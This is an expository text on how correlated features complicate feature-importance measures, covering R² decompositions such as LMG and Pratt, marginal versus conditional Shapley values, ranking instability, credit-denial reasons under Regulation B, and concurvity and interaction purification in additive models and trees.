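If the features are uncorrelated, the last part is zero and R² splits exactly. Each feature then accounts for the square of its weight, and all the rules below give that answer. In the house data, the three parts are

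0.659 = 1.175 + 0.100 − 0.616

The size term alone has a higher variance than the actual prices, whose variance is 1. The joint part is negative because large houses usually get a big positive term for size and a negative term for rooms, which partly cancel. This part is zero if either weight is zero, so it depends on both features equally, and there is no arithmetic reason to assign it to one of them.

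### Order of entry and the LMG average

An analyst can avoid the joint term by adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the rise in R². The split then depends on the order, as it does with residualising. Rooms gets 0.436 if it enters first and 0.019 if it enters last, while size gets 0.640 if first and 0.223 if last. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a "first come first serve system".

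In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging over all possible orders, a rule now known as LMG after their initials:

size: (0.640 + 0.223) / 2 = 0.432

rooms: (0.436 + 0.019) / 2 = 0.227

We can also see LMG as a way of splitting what the features share. The unique contribution of size is 0.223 and that of rooms is 0.019. Either feature could supply the remaining 0.417, and LMG gives half of it to each.

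According to Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, the proposal attracted little attention at first, probably because it takes so much computation. Ten features require 1,024 regressions, one for each subset. Researchers in several fields later rediscovered the rule under other names, and in 1992 Stufken pointed out that it was an application of the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley had introduced this value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Each member receives the amount by which the proceeds rise when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

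Shapley's rule is the only one that divides up the whole amount and also satisfies three axioms, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. For R², they amount to the following:

- Symmetry: two features get equal shares if they always raise R² by the same amount, whichever other features are already in the model.
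- Dummy: a feature that never raises R² gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an analyst adds up the R² values from two cities, each feature's share of the total is the sum of its shares in the two cities.

LMG shares are also never negative, because adding a feature to a least-squares model cannot lower its R² on the data used to fit it.

The dummy axiom does not guarantee that a feature the joint model doesn't use gets zero credit. In the earlier example, the joint model would not use rooms if rooms correlated with price at 0.72 instead of 0.66. But rooms would still have an R² of 0.518 on its own, and LMG would give it half of that, 0.259. This is more than its share in the original data, where the model does use it.

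### Pratt's rule and a proportional rule

Pratt's rule multiplies each feature's weight by its correlation with the target:

size: 1.084 × 0.80 = 0.867

rooms: −0.316 × 0.66 = −0.208

These shares also add up to 0.659. Each one is the covariance of a feature's term with the whole prediction, so Pratt's rule gives each feature the variance of its own term plus −0.308, which is half of the joint part. With two features, LMG moves some of the credit that Pratt's rule gives the feature with the larger weight to the other feature. The amount moved is 0.436 here, which is half the squared correlation times the difference between the squared weights.

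John Pratt derived his rule in 1987 from axioms based on symmetry and on invariance to rescaling or recombining the features. Under this rule, it does not matter how finely the analyst divides the features. Suppose the data list rooms twice under different names. Pratt's rule still gives the two copies −0.208 in total, however the model splits the weight between them. LMG now averages over the orders of three features, so the credit for size falls from 0.432 to 0.362 and the total for rooms rises from 0.227 to 0.297, although the houses and predictions have not changed. Kumar and colleagues work out the same effect for explanations of single predictions.

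The obvious objection to Pratt's rule is that a share of explained variance should not be negative. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) notes that a covariance-based share becomes negative when two terms are negatively correlated and the other one has a much larger variance, as is the case for rooms. Its share is −0.208 because the rooms term usually moves against the prediction. This does not mean that rooms makes the model worse, since R² would fall slightly without it. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo nevertheless defended the axioms in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (2018), a response to the statistician Ulrike Grömping.

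Barry Feldman's 2005 rule, PMVD, avoids both negative shares and credit for features with zero weight. It also averages over orders, but it gives some orders more influence than others. With two features, it divides R² in proportion to the squared weights, so size gets 0.607 and rooms 0.052. However, the rule is not additive, because proportions calculated separately for two cities generally do not add up to the proportions for their total.

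| Rule | Size | Rooms | Can a share be negative? | Credit for a feature with zero weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size enters first | 0.640 | 0.019 | No | Only if it enters before the others |
| Rooms enters first | 0.223 | 0.436 | No | Only if it enters before the others |
| LMG | 0.432 | 0.227 | No | Yes, if it correlates with the target |
| PMVD | 0.607 | 0.052 | No | No |
| Pratt | 0.867 | −0.208 | Yes | No |

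The rules also produce different results for suppressors. In the brain-signal example, Pratt's rule assigns no credit to the channel that records only the heartbeat, while LMG assigns it a quarter of R² and PMVD a third.

In *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R*, Groemping presents software for calculating six importance measures and recommends two of them, LMG and PMVD. For the house data, LMG gives rooms a share of 0.227, while PMVD gives 0.052. An analyst who reports either number should therefore say which measure produced it.

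*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) objects to Shapley values more fundamentally. Shapley values define a feature's importance using all the models that leave some features out, even if nobody is interested in those models. If several features are perfect copies of each other, the importance of any one of them should be impossible to estimate, and a method should return an infinitely wide confidence interval. LMG instead divides the credit equally among the copies, which is a reasonable convention but isn't supported by evidence in the data.

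### Two ways to explain a single prediction

Shapley values are now used more often to explain single predictions, largely because of SHAP, a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. In this use, they divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a house one standard deviation above average in size and half a standard deviation above average in rooms, the model predicts 1.084 − 0.158 = 0.926. The average prediction is 0, so the amount to divide is 0.926.

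To apply Shapley's rule, we need to know what the model would predict if it knew only some of the features. There are two common ways to fill in the rest. The marginal version draws the missing values from all houses, ignoring the values we know. The conditional version draws them only from houses that match the known values. If the average of each feature changes in a straight line with the other, the results are:

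| Known features | Marginal average prediction | Conditional average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Size only | 1.084 | 0.800 |
| Rooms only | −0.158 | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.926 | 0.926 |

In the marginal version, learning the size always adds 1.084 and learning the number of rooms always subtracts 0.158, in either order. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the general formula for a linear model:

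marginal Shapley value = weight × (feature value − average feature value)

So for linear models, the marginal version gives the same information as the weights, plus a comparison with the average house, and it has all the weights' problems.

The conditional version does depend on the order, so we have to average:

size: (0.800 + 0.596) / 2 = 0.698

rooms: (0.330 + 0.126) / 2 = 0.228

Rooms now gets positive credit, because houses with more rooms are usually larger and the model gives large houses high prices.

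Marginal and conditional Shapley values disagree in the same way as the two divisions of R². Across all houses, the covariance of each feature's marginal Shapley values with the predictions gives Pratt's shares, 0.867 and −0.208. The same calculation with conditional values gives the LMG shares, 0.432 and 0.227. Anyone who prefers LMG for the whole model and marginal values for single houses is therefore using two different ideas of credit.

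### Which version should we use?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal version with a small example. A model has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1 and always equal. It outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The average output is 0.5, so when both features are 1 and the output is 1, the credit to divide is 0.5. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, because knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output. The marginal version gives 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂.

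Janzing and colleagues base their argument on what causes the model's output. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, however the real properties affect one another. To find the effect of one number, we should therefore set it by hand while the others keep their usual distribution, as the marginal version does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right, and that researchers who tried to bring SHAP closer to its definition made it worse.

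Kumar and colleagues see serious problems with both versions. The conditional one needs a model of how the features depend on each other, which is difficult to build when there are many features. Its results also change when someone adds a redundant feature, so two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers. The marginal version evaluates the model on cases that may be impossible. In their example, a third feature is the product of the first two, and filling in its value independently breaks that relationship. The model was not trained on such cases, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. This matters less for a purely linear model, which follows the same formula everywhere. Kumar and colleagues also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so the explanations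 did not reveal the discrimination.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on what the explanation is for. The marginal version is "true to the model" and the conditional one is "true to the data". They tested this with one example of each kind.

For the first, they trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The applicant's predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test was nearly certain to favour that ranking because the model was linear in the log odds. In such a model, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value.

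The second example used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model and compared how highly marginal and conditional values ranked the 40 genes. Conditional values found more of them, because the lasso often picks one gene from a correlated group and conditional values spread its credit to the others. Marginal values also spread credit this way when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net. A biologist looking for genes to test would rather have a few false leads than miss a relevant gene because the model gave the weight to a correlated one.

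Chen and colleagues also think it can be useful to credit features that a model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in 25,535 people without using body mass index. The conditional version gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the excluded feature were a person's race, an auditor might want to know that the model can partly reconstruct it.

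But conditional credit does not show that a feature causes anything. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) criticizes the conditional version for treating correlation as causation. If the causal order is known, it can determine which feature gets the shared credit. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) gives formulas for causal Shapley values with two features, in which the cause enters first and the effect second. In the house example, size gets 0.800 and rooms 0.126 if size influences the number of rooms, while size gets 0.596 and rooms 0.330 if the influence runs the other way. Kumar and colleagues consider a similar method's heavy dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation, but this dependence seems unavoidable because the correlations are the same whichever way the influence runs.

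### Can we at least rank the features?

A ranking asks for less than exact shares. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that correlation can rule out even a satisfactory ranking. They consider a group of trained models, each of which gives every feature an importance, such as the average absolute size of its Shapley values. They define three properties of a ranking:

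- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for all the models.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes a condition called the Rashomon property. For any two features j and k in the same correlated group, some model gives j more importance than k, and another does the reverse.

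The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say j. A stable ranking then puts j first for every model, including the one that gives k more importance. But a faithful ranking has to put k first for that model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and it is correct. But it doesn't use correlation, and it shows little more than that one ranking cannot match two models that rank features differently. The Rashomon property as they define it also doesn't require the models to be accurate, unlike the Rashomon set, which contains only good models. The formula "price = rooms" ranks the features differently from the house model, and would do so even if size and rooms were uncorrelated. The theorem is interesting only if accurate models also rank features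 differently.

Two further theorems are meant to show that correlated features have the Rashomon property. The first assumes that two features, j and k, are interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves their relationship with the target unchanged. Any model that favours j then has an equally accurate mirror image that favours k. This argument works for any class of models that contains the mirror images. The second theorem claims that the property holds for any correlated features if training is random and treats all features alike. Its proof relies on each feature being equally likely to be favoured, which again requires the features to be interchangeable, and correlated features need not be.

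Size and rooms are a counterexample. Their correlation is 0.90, but a linear model has an R² of at most 0.561 if its weight on rooms is at least as large, ignoring signs, as its weight on size. In samples of 100 houses, the size weight exceeds the rooms weight by 0.768 on average, with a typical error of 0.060. Nearly every sample ranks size above rooms, even though both weights are hard to estimate precisely. By contrast, the two records of floor area in the lasso example are almost interchangeable, and a small change in the sample reversed their order.

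In the preprint's experiment on 32,581 Lending Club loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none was unstable. Caraker and colleagues explain that instability requires both high correlation and similar importance, which is a narrower claim than the one in their abstract. It is unclear how similar the importance has to be. With a correlation of 0.90 and true effects that differed by 0.2, rankings reversed 48% of the time in one of their experiments and never in another.

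### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets. The models for each dataset differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. A dataset counted as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

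These numbers show that rankings from a single model are often unreliable, but 68% is hard to interpret. A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair is unstable, and datasets with many features have hundreds or thousands of pairs. The unstable pair may be two features that hardly matter. The criterion also covers only correlated pairs, so the figure does not measure how often uncorrelated ones change order.

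Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models will miss many pairs that are only slightly unstable. But a sample that small can also overstate a pair's instability. They calculate that a pair that truly reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. In a dataset with a hundred such pairs, we would expect seven or eight to exceed it.

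### Averaging and reporting ties

DASH, the proposed remedy, trains many models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance. If two features are interchangeable, their averages converge and DASH reports a tie. If one matters more on average, the difference becomes clearer as the number of models grows. In simulated data with correlated features, the order of a pair changed 3–4% of the time with averages over 25 models, compared with 16–19% with single models.

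Some pairs need many more models. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour cell nuclei, worst perimeter and worst area, correlate at 0.98. Single models disagreed about their order 48% of the time, and averages over 25 models still did so 29.8% of the time. To keep reversals below 5%, the preprint gives the formula

number of models = 2.71 × (variance of the difference in importance) / (average difference)²

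which comes to about 120 models for this pair.

Averages over a limited number of models are almost never exactly equal, so the DASH preprint treats two features as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. Training more models shrinks the standard error, which may turn some ties into rankings. A tie can mean that the features are equally important or that there were too few models to tell them apart.

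Caraker and colleagues say that DASH gives up completeness to gain stability. By their definition, it also gives up faithfulness, because a faithful ranking must put j above k whenever the model gives j more importance, and a tie does not do this. They avoid this conclusion by counting a ranking as unfaithful only if it puts the features in the wrong order. DASH describes what a training procedure tends to produce. That description is useful to a scientist who wants replicable results, but it may be wrong about the particular model somebody uses.

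### Reasons for refusing a loan

This difference has legal consequences in the United States. When a lender refuses credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to a statement of reasons. The rule, quoted in the BankersOnline forum thread *reg b adverse action*, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough.

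The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. It can instead use the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The reasons must relate to factors that the system scored. As of August 2026, the bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* still included the notification rules, in section 1002.9.

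If the score is a sum of points, the marginal Shapley value of each factor is exactly the applicant's points for that factor minus the average across all applicants. Conditional Shapley values would be risky here because they can give credit to a factor that the model ignores, and a lender who cited that factor would break the rule that only scored factors may be cited.

The two methods can disagree even without retraining. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If all applicants average 35 and 50, comparing the applicant with them gives shortfalls of 15 and 20, so payment history is the main reason. If applicants near the pass mark average 38 and 42, comparing the applicant with them gives shortfalls of 18 and 12, so income is the main reason.

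Caraker and colleagues simulated what happens when a lender retrains its model. They generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three uncorrelated features, then trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal varied between models, most often because salary and bonus changed places. For such cases, they recommend averaging over many models and naming tied features as joint reasons.

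When salary and bonus both lowered the score, it is sensible for a lender to name both. Regulation B allows this because it requires the principal reasons but not a complete ranking. But the refusal came from one model, and the notice has to explain that model's decision. If salary lowered its score a lot and bonus hardly did, an average over 24 other models doesn't justify telling the applicant otherwise.

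## Do additive curves, trees and interaction terms split more cleanly?

In a linear model, every extra square metre adds the same amount to a house's price, whether the house is tiny or huge. Generalised additive models drop this restriction. They replace each weight with a curve, known as a shape function, that can rise, fall or level off:

prediction = b + f₁(size) + f₂(rooms)

Each curve depends on only one feature, whether it is a smooth function, a sum of small decision trees or a small neural network. A reader can plot the curves, read off what each one contributes for a given house and add the contributions, so the prediction still splits exactly into parts. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

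The split is not unique, though, because adding 1 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 1 from every value of f₂ leaves all predictions unchanged. *DNAMite* (2024), an additive model for survival times, fixes this by requiring each curve's values to sum to zero over the training data. Correlated features cause a harder problem.

### Concurvity

Concurvity is the counterpart of multicollinearity for curves. It occurs when some curve of one feature nearly equals a combination of curves of the other features. A model can then add that curve to the first feature's term and subtract the matching combination from the other features' terms, and its predictions hardly change.

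*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is a normally distributed number with mean zero and x₂ is its absolute value. The two features are uncorrelated, so a linear model would give them stable weights. But an additive model can bend the curve for x₁ into a V, which reproduces x₂ exactly. If the target is x₂, the model can put the whole effect in either curve or half in each, so its individual curves can be arbitrary.

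Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four of the methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves could differ greatly. In data on 6,172 Florida defendants, one model had an almost flat curve for race, and a slightly less accurate one showed a strong racial effect. Length of stay had a large influence on the predicted risk of reoffending in one model but none in another.

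The model with the flat race curve adds the most useful feature at each step, so correlated features can absorb the effect of race. A flat curve for race is therefore weak evidence that the predictions don't differ by race. When Chang and colleagues removed race from a model that uses all the features more evenly, its loss rose by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants, though the 6% figure is very uncertain because there were only 31 of them.

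Correlation doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, someone had filled in missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. Curves made from trees show the drop, but a smooth spline can't, and it underestimates the risk for other patients with values near 332. Chang and colleagues prefer the tree-based methods, partly for this reason.

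Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, overlaid the curves from four methods of fitting additive models, one based on trees and three on neural networks, and found them strikingly similar. This agreement is reassuring about the methods, but they may all be biased toward the same one of several equally good splits.

### Penalising curves that move together

Siems and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity during training. They added a penalty to the usual error, equal to a constant λ times the average absolute correlation between pairs of transformed features, such as f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂). If all these correlations are zero, exact concurvity is impossible.

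In one test, the target depended only on x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Networks trained with the penalty usually relied on x₁. When the two features were identical, the networks relied on one or the other, much as the lasso does with nearly identical features.

On house prices in Californian districts, the penalty reduced the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the typical prediction error rose by about 10%. Siems and colleagues also trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it, and the importance of each feature varied less between the networks trained with it. But for pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, because some networks relied on one feature and some on the other. The penalty therefore makes the curves in any one network easier to tell apart, but which feature the network relies on can still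 depend on its random starting weights.

The house data show why the penalty tends to select features. Straight lines in size and rooms have an absolute correlation of 0.90 for any nonzero slopes. Making a line less steep doesn't lower that correlation, so reducing the penalty requires flattening the line completely, which removes the feature, or bending it into another shape.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) object in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that uncorrelated curves may still depend on each other nonlinearly. They tested the penalty on two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a target that included the smaller of the two values. Stronger penalties made the curves less correlated, but the curves remained dependent, and it was still hard to tell what each feature contributed.

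Zhang and colleagues also show that a small set of features may not be the right one. In simulated data, a model with the three features that directly affect the target had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing one of those features with one of its causes gave an error of 0.539. They would rather give domain experts several good models than a single one, which makes sense if the experts know something about the causes that can't be learned from the data.

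*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that part of a feature's curve is still identifiable under concurvity. Concurvity makes it unclear whether a shared component belongs to one curve, the other or both. Removing everything in a feature's curve that the other features can account for also removes that ambiguous component, and leaves an identifiable residual effect. This is the same idea as surplus rooms, and it has the same drawback, since nobody can define the residual effect without mentioning the other features.

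### When one feature's effect depends on another

An additive model has no interactions. Suppose that a garden raises the price of a city house by one unit and makes no difference elsewhere. Let x₁ be 1 for houses with a garden and x₂ be 1 for houses in the city, with both 0 otherwise. The garden premium is then

f = x₁ × x₂

Let p₁ be the share of houses with a garden and p₂ the share in the city, and suppose the two features are independent. The average premium is p₁p₂. Among houses with a given value of x₁, the average is x₁p₂. The main effect of x₁ is the difference between these averages:

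main effect of garden = p₂(x₁ − p₁)

By the same reasoning, the main effect of the city is p₁(x₂ − p₂). Subtracting the overall average and both main effects from f leaves the interaction, (x₁ − p₁)(x₂ − p₂).

So a garden's "own" effect is p₂, the share of houses in the city. It is 0.9 in a region where nine houses out of ten are urban and 0.1 where one in ten is. If half of all houses have gardens, the variance of the premium splits as follows:

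| Share of houses in the city | Garden | City | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9% | 9% |

The formula is the same in every row, so an analyst who calls gardens unimportant in the first region and dominant in the third is describing where the houses are, not a change in the model.

A model can also store this function with different main effects. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give four versions of one function of two 0/1 features that seem to contradict each other. Four such versions of the garden premium are:

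| Constant | Garden (without / with) | City (outside / inside) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 if both |
| 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | −1 if at least one |
| 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | −0.5 if exactly one |
| 0.25 | −0.25 / 0.25 | −0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 if both or neither, −0.25 if exactly one |

All four versions give the same premium for every house. But someone reading the top row would conclude that gardens and cities matter only together, while someone reading the next row would conclude that each adds a full unit and that the two partly cancel when combined.

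One quantity is the same in all of them:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1

The constant and the main effects cancel out of this difference, so it is zero for every additive model. Di Cecco uses this difference to train neural networks with fewer interactions. For each feature, the method takes two cases, swaps that feature's values between them, and penalises the square of the corresponding difference. On the Californian house prices, a mild penalty removed 91% of the average squared difference and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008, from about 0.370. Most of the interactions the network had learned were therefore unnecessary for prediction. A nearly additive network had a much larger error, 0.470, mainly because prices depend jointly on latitude and longitude.

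### How centring changes a main effect

Statisticians often add an interaction to a linear model by including the product of two features. Take another invented house model, with floor area in square metres and price in thousands of euros:

price = 50 + 3 × area − 20 × rooms + 0.25 × area × rooms

Another room changes the price by −20 + 0.25 × area, which is +5 for a house of 100 square metres. The weight of −20 on rooms can look as if extra rooms lower the price, but it is the effect of another room only in a house with an area of zero.

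Now centre the area by subtracting 100 from it. The same model becomes

price = 350 + 3 × (area − 100) + 5 × rooms + 0.25 × (area − 100) × rooms

Centring changes the weight on rooms from −20 to +5 but leaves every prediction and the weight on the product unchanged. Centring at the average is usually more useful because the main effect then describes a typical house, but the weight's meaning still depends on the choice of centre.

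When the features are correlated, centring doesn't fully separate the main effects from the interaction. For standardised size and rooms,

size × rooms = (size² + rooms²) / 2 − (size − rooms)² / 2

The first term on the right is a sum of two curves, one for each feature. The other term varies little, because size and rooms rarely differ much. If the features follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.90, two separate curves can account for about 99% of the product's variance, compared with none at a correlation of zero. An analyst with the usual mix of houses would therefore find it hard to tell an interaction from two curved main effects.

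### Functional ANOVA and purification

Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, gives rules for choosing one split. It writes any function as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, and so on for larger groups:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

When features are independent, the decomposition is unique if each component averages to zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. This condition gives the bottom row of the table above when half the houses have gardens and half are in the city. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) notes that when features are dependent, the decomposition is generally not unique without further conditions.

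In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a version for dependent features. It weights each combination of feature values, usually by how common that combination is in the data, and fits all the components together. Under these weights, each interaction must be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features, so it contains only what the main effects cannot explain.

Lengerich and colleagues, who include Hooker, developed a simple way to calculate this decomposition for models made of steps, such as sums of trees. They call it purification. Here it is for the garden premium, starting from the top row of the table and giving the four kinds of house equal weight:

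1. The interaction averages 0 over houses without a garden and 0.5 over houses with one. Move these averages into the garden's main effect.
2. What remains averages −0.25 outside the city and 0.25 inside it. Move these averages into the city's main effect.
3. The garden's main effect is now 0 or 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Move that average into the constant.

The bottom row shows the result. When features are dependent, removing one feature's averages can change the other's, so the algorithm repeats the first two steps until nothing is left to move. Nearly everything moved in the first round in simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, but strong correlation slows the process.

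Purification can greatly change how a model looks. In a boosted-tree model of the Californian prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This pattern disappeared once purification moved the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the main effects. For the Florida defendants, many raw main effects had the opposite sign from those in other models, and purification brought the models' main effects much closer together.

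Purification can also change the conclusions drawn from experiments. An earlier study had tested whether random forests, which average many trees, can detect interactions between genetic variants, with results that looked discouraging. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas that had generated the study's data. They found that every formula with an interaction had one of the same strength, but that the main effects were three times as large in one formula as in another. They concluded that the forests had mostly favoured interactions between features with strong main effects.

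Some developers avoid purification by fitting the main effects first, freezing them and then adding interactions, as in *DNAMite*. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. When Lengerich and colleagues purified another model fitted in two stages, the curve for a blood test changed noticeably because interactions had absorbed some of its main effect.

The result also depends on the weight given to each combination of feature values. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, weights from the data, and a mixture of the two, and got main effects of different strengths. They think the weights should match the true distribution of cases, but nobody knows that distribution exactly, and it is hardest to estimate for rare combinations.

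Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, later proved that two conditions are enough to guarantee a unique decomposition. Roughly, no group of features may exactly determine another, and the remaining dependence must not be too extreme. The wage data fail the first condition because age and education determine experience.

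Correlated features remain a problem even when the decomposition is unique. The linear house model has no interaction to purify, so Hooker's version returns its two terms, 1.084 × size and −0.316 × rooms, unchanged, and their variances still don't add up to the variance of the prediction.

### When the output is curved

A model can be additive on one scale and have interactions on another. Logistic regression adds up weights to get the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. An S-shaped curve then turns the log-odds into a probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two 0/1 features adds 2:

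| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| One | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

Either feature alone adds 0.101 to the probability, but together they add 0.482, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. The features interact strongly on the probability scale even though they don't interact in the log-odds. A doctor who tells a patient how much a risk factor matters is usually thinking in probabilities, and on that scale the answer depends on the patient's other risk factors.

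Taking a logarithm can also remove an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues point out that x₁ × x₂ has an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. Whether two features interact therefore depends on the scale we use to measure the outcome.

Researchers often report the weights of a logistic regression as odds ratios. A weight of 2 means the feature multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e², or 7.39. Unlike the weights in a linear model, this ratio can change when an analyst adds or removes an unrelated feature. Suppose each feature in the table is present in half of all cases, independently of the other, and the analyst leaves one out. Cases without the remaining feature have an average probability of (0.018 + 0.119) / 2 = 0.069, and those with it have (0.119 + 0.500) / 2 = 0.310. The odds are 0.074 and 0.448, so the odds ratio falls from 7.39 to 6.09.

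Both ratios are correct. One compares cases that have the same value of the other feature, while 6.09 compares whole groups in which that feature varies. They differ because averaging probabilities and then calculating odds is not the same as averaging the log-odds. Adding a feature to the model can therefore change an odds ratio even when the two features are unrelated.

With three or more possible outcomes, even the direction of a curve can mislead. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) explains that a feature's influence on one class depends on its curves for all the classes. The probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores, so adding the same curve to every class doesn't change them. The paper illustrates this with toy models whose curves all rise in one version and all fall in another, but in both versions the probability of one class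 rises and those of the other two fall.

### What a split in a tree means

A decision tree represents interactions through the order of its tests. A tree for the garden premium can first test whether a house is in the city. If it isn't, the premium is 0. If it is, the tree tests whether the house has a garden, and the premium is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The garden test applies only to city houses, so its meaning depends on the result of the test above it. Another tree can test for a garden first and the city second. The two trees make identical predictions, but in the first, gardens seem irrelevant to houses outside the city, while in the second, location seems irrelevant to houses without gardens.

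Lipton's example description of a node, "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", is complete only if the node is at the top of the tree. Further down, the node includes only those patients who also met the conditions of the earlier splits.

When features are correlated, splitting on the same feature can have opposite effects in different parts of a tree. Suppose the equation for the house data holds exactly on average and the features are normally distributed. If a tree first splits houses at the average number of rooms, those with more rooms are on average 1.05 standard deviations more expensive than those with fewer. If it first narrows the houses to one size and then splits them at the average number of rooms for that size, those with more rooms are on average 0.22 standard deviations cheaper.

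Trees can also represent functions without interactions, but the lack of interactions may be hard to see. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains how to convert an additive model with stepwise curves into a tree that asks about each feature at most once along a path. For three features with four steps each, the curves need only 12 numbers plus a constant, but the tree can have 64 endpoints. A reader would have to compare many branches to notice that each feature has the same effect in all of them.

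### Explaining one region at a time

If a feature's effect differs between groups, an analyst can describe each group separately. Julia Herbinger's *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023) describes averaging over all cases as a source of aggregation bias. For example, if a feature raises predictions for half the cases and lowers them equally for the rest, its average effect is zero, so a plot of that average is flat.

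Herbinger and colleagues developed GADGET, a method for finding better groups. It works with any model and calculates how each case's prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. It then tries simple ways of dividing the data and picks the one that makes these changes most similar within the resulting groups. It keeps dividing the groups until further splits no longer help.

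MCML's *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), an article from a German research centre, illustrates GADGET with bike rentals. Averaged over all days, predicted demand rises around midday. GADGET first separates working days from other days. On working days, demand peaks during the morning and evening commutes, while on other days it shifts towards midday. GADGET then splits working days by temperature to refine their pattern.

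One split is enough for the garden premium, because a garden adds exactly 1 inside the city and 0 outside it. Gradual interactions are harder to split. In the model with a product of area and rooms, the effect of another room rises from −7.5 to +17.5 as the area increases from 50 to 150 square metres. Splitting at 100 square metres halves this range within each group, and halving it again takes four groups. The explanation gets longer each time, and no finite number of groups makes the effect constant.

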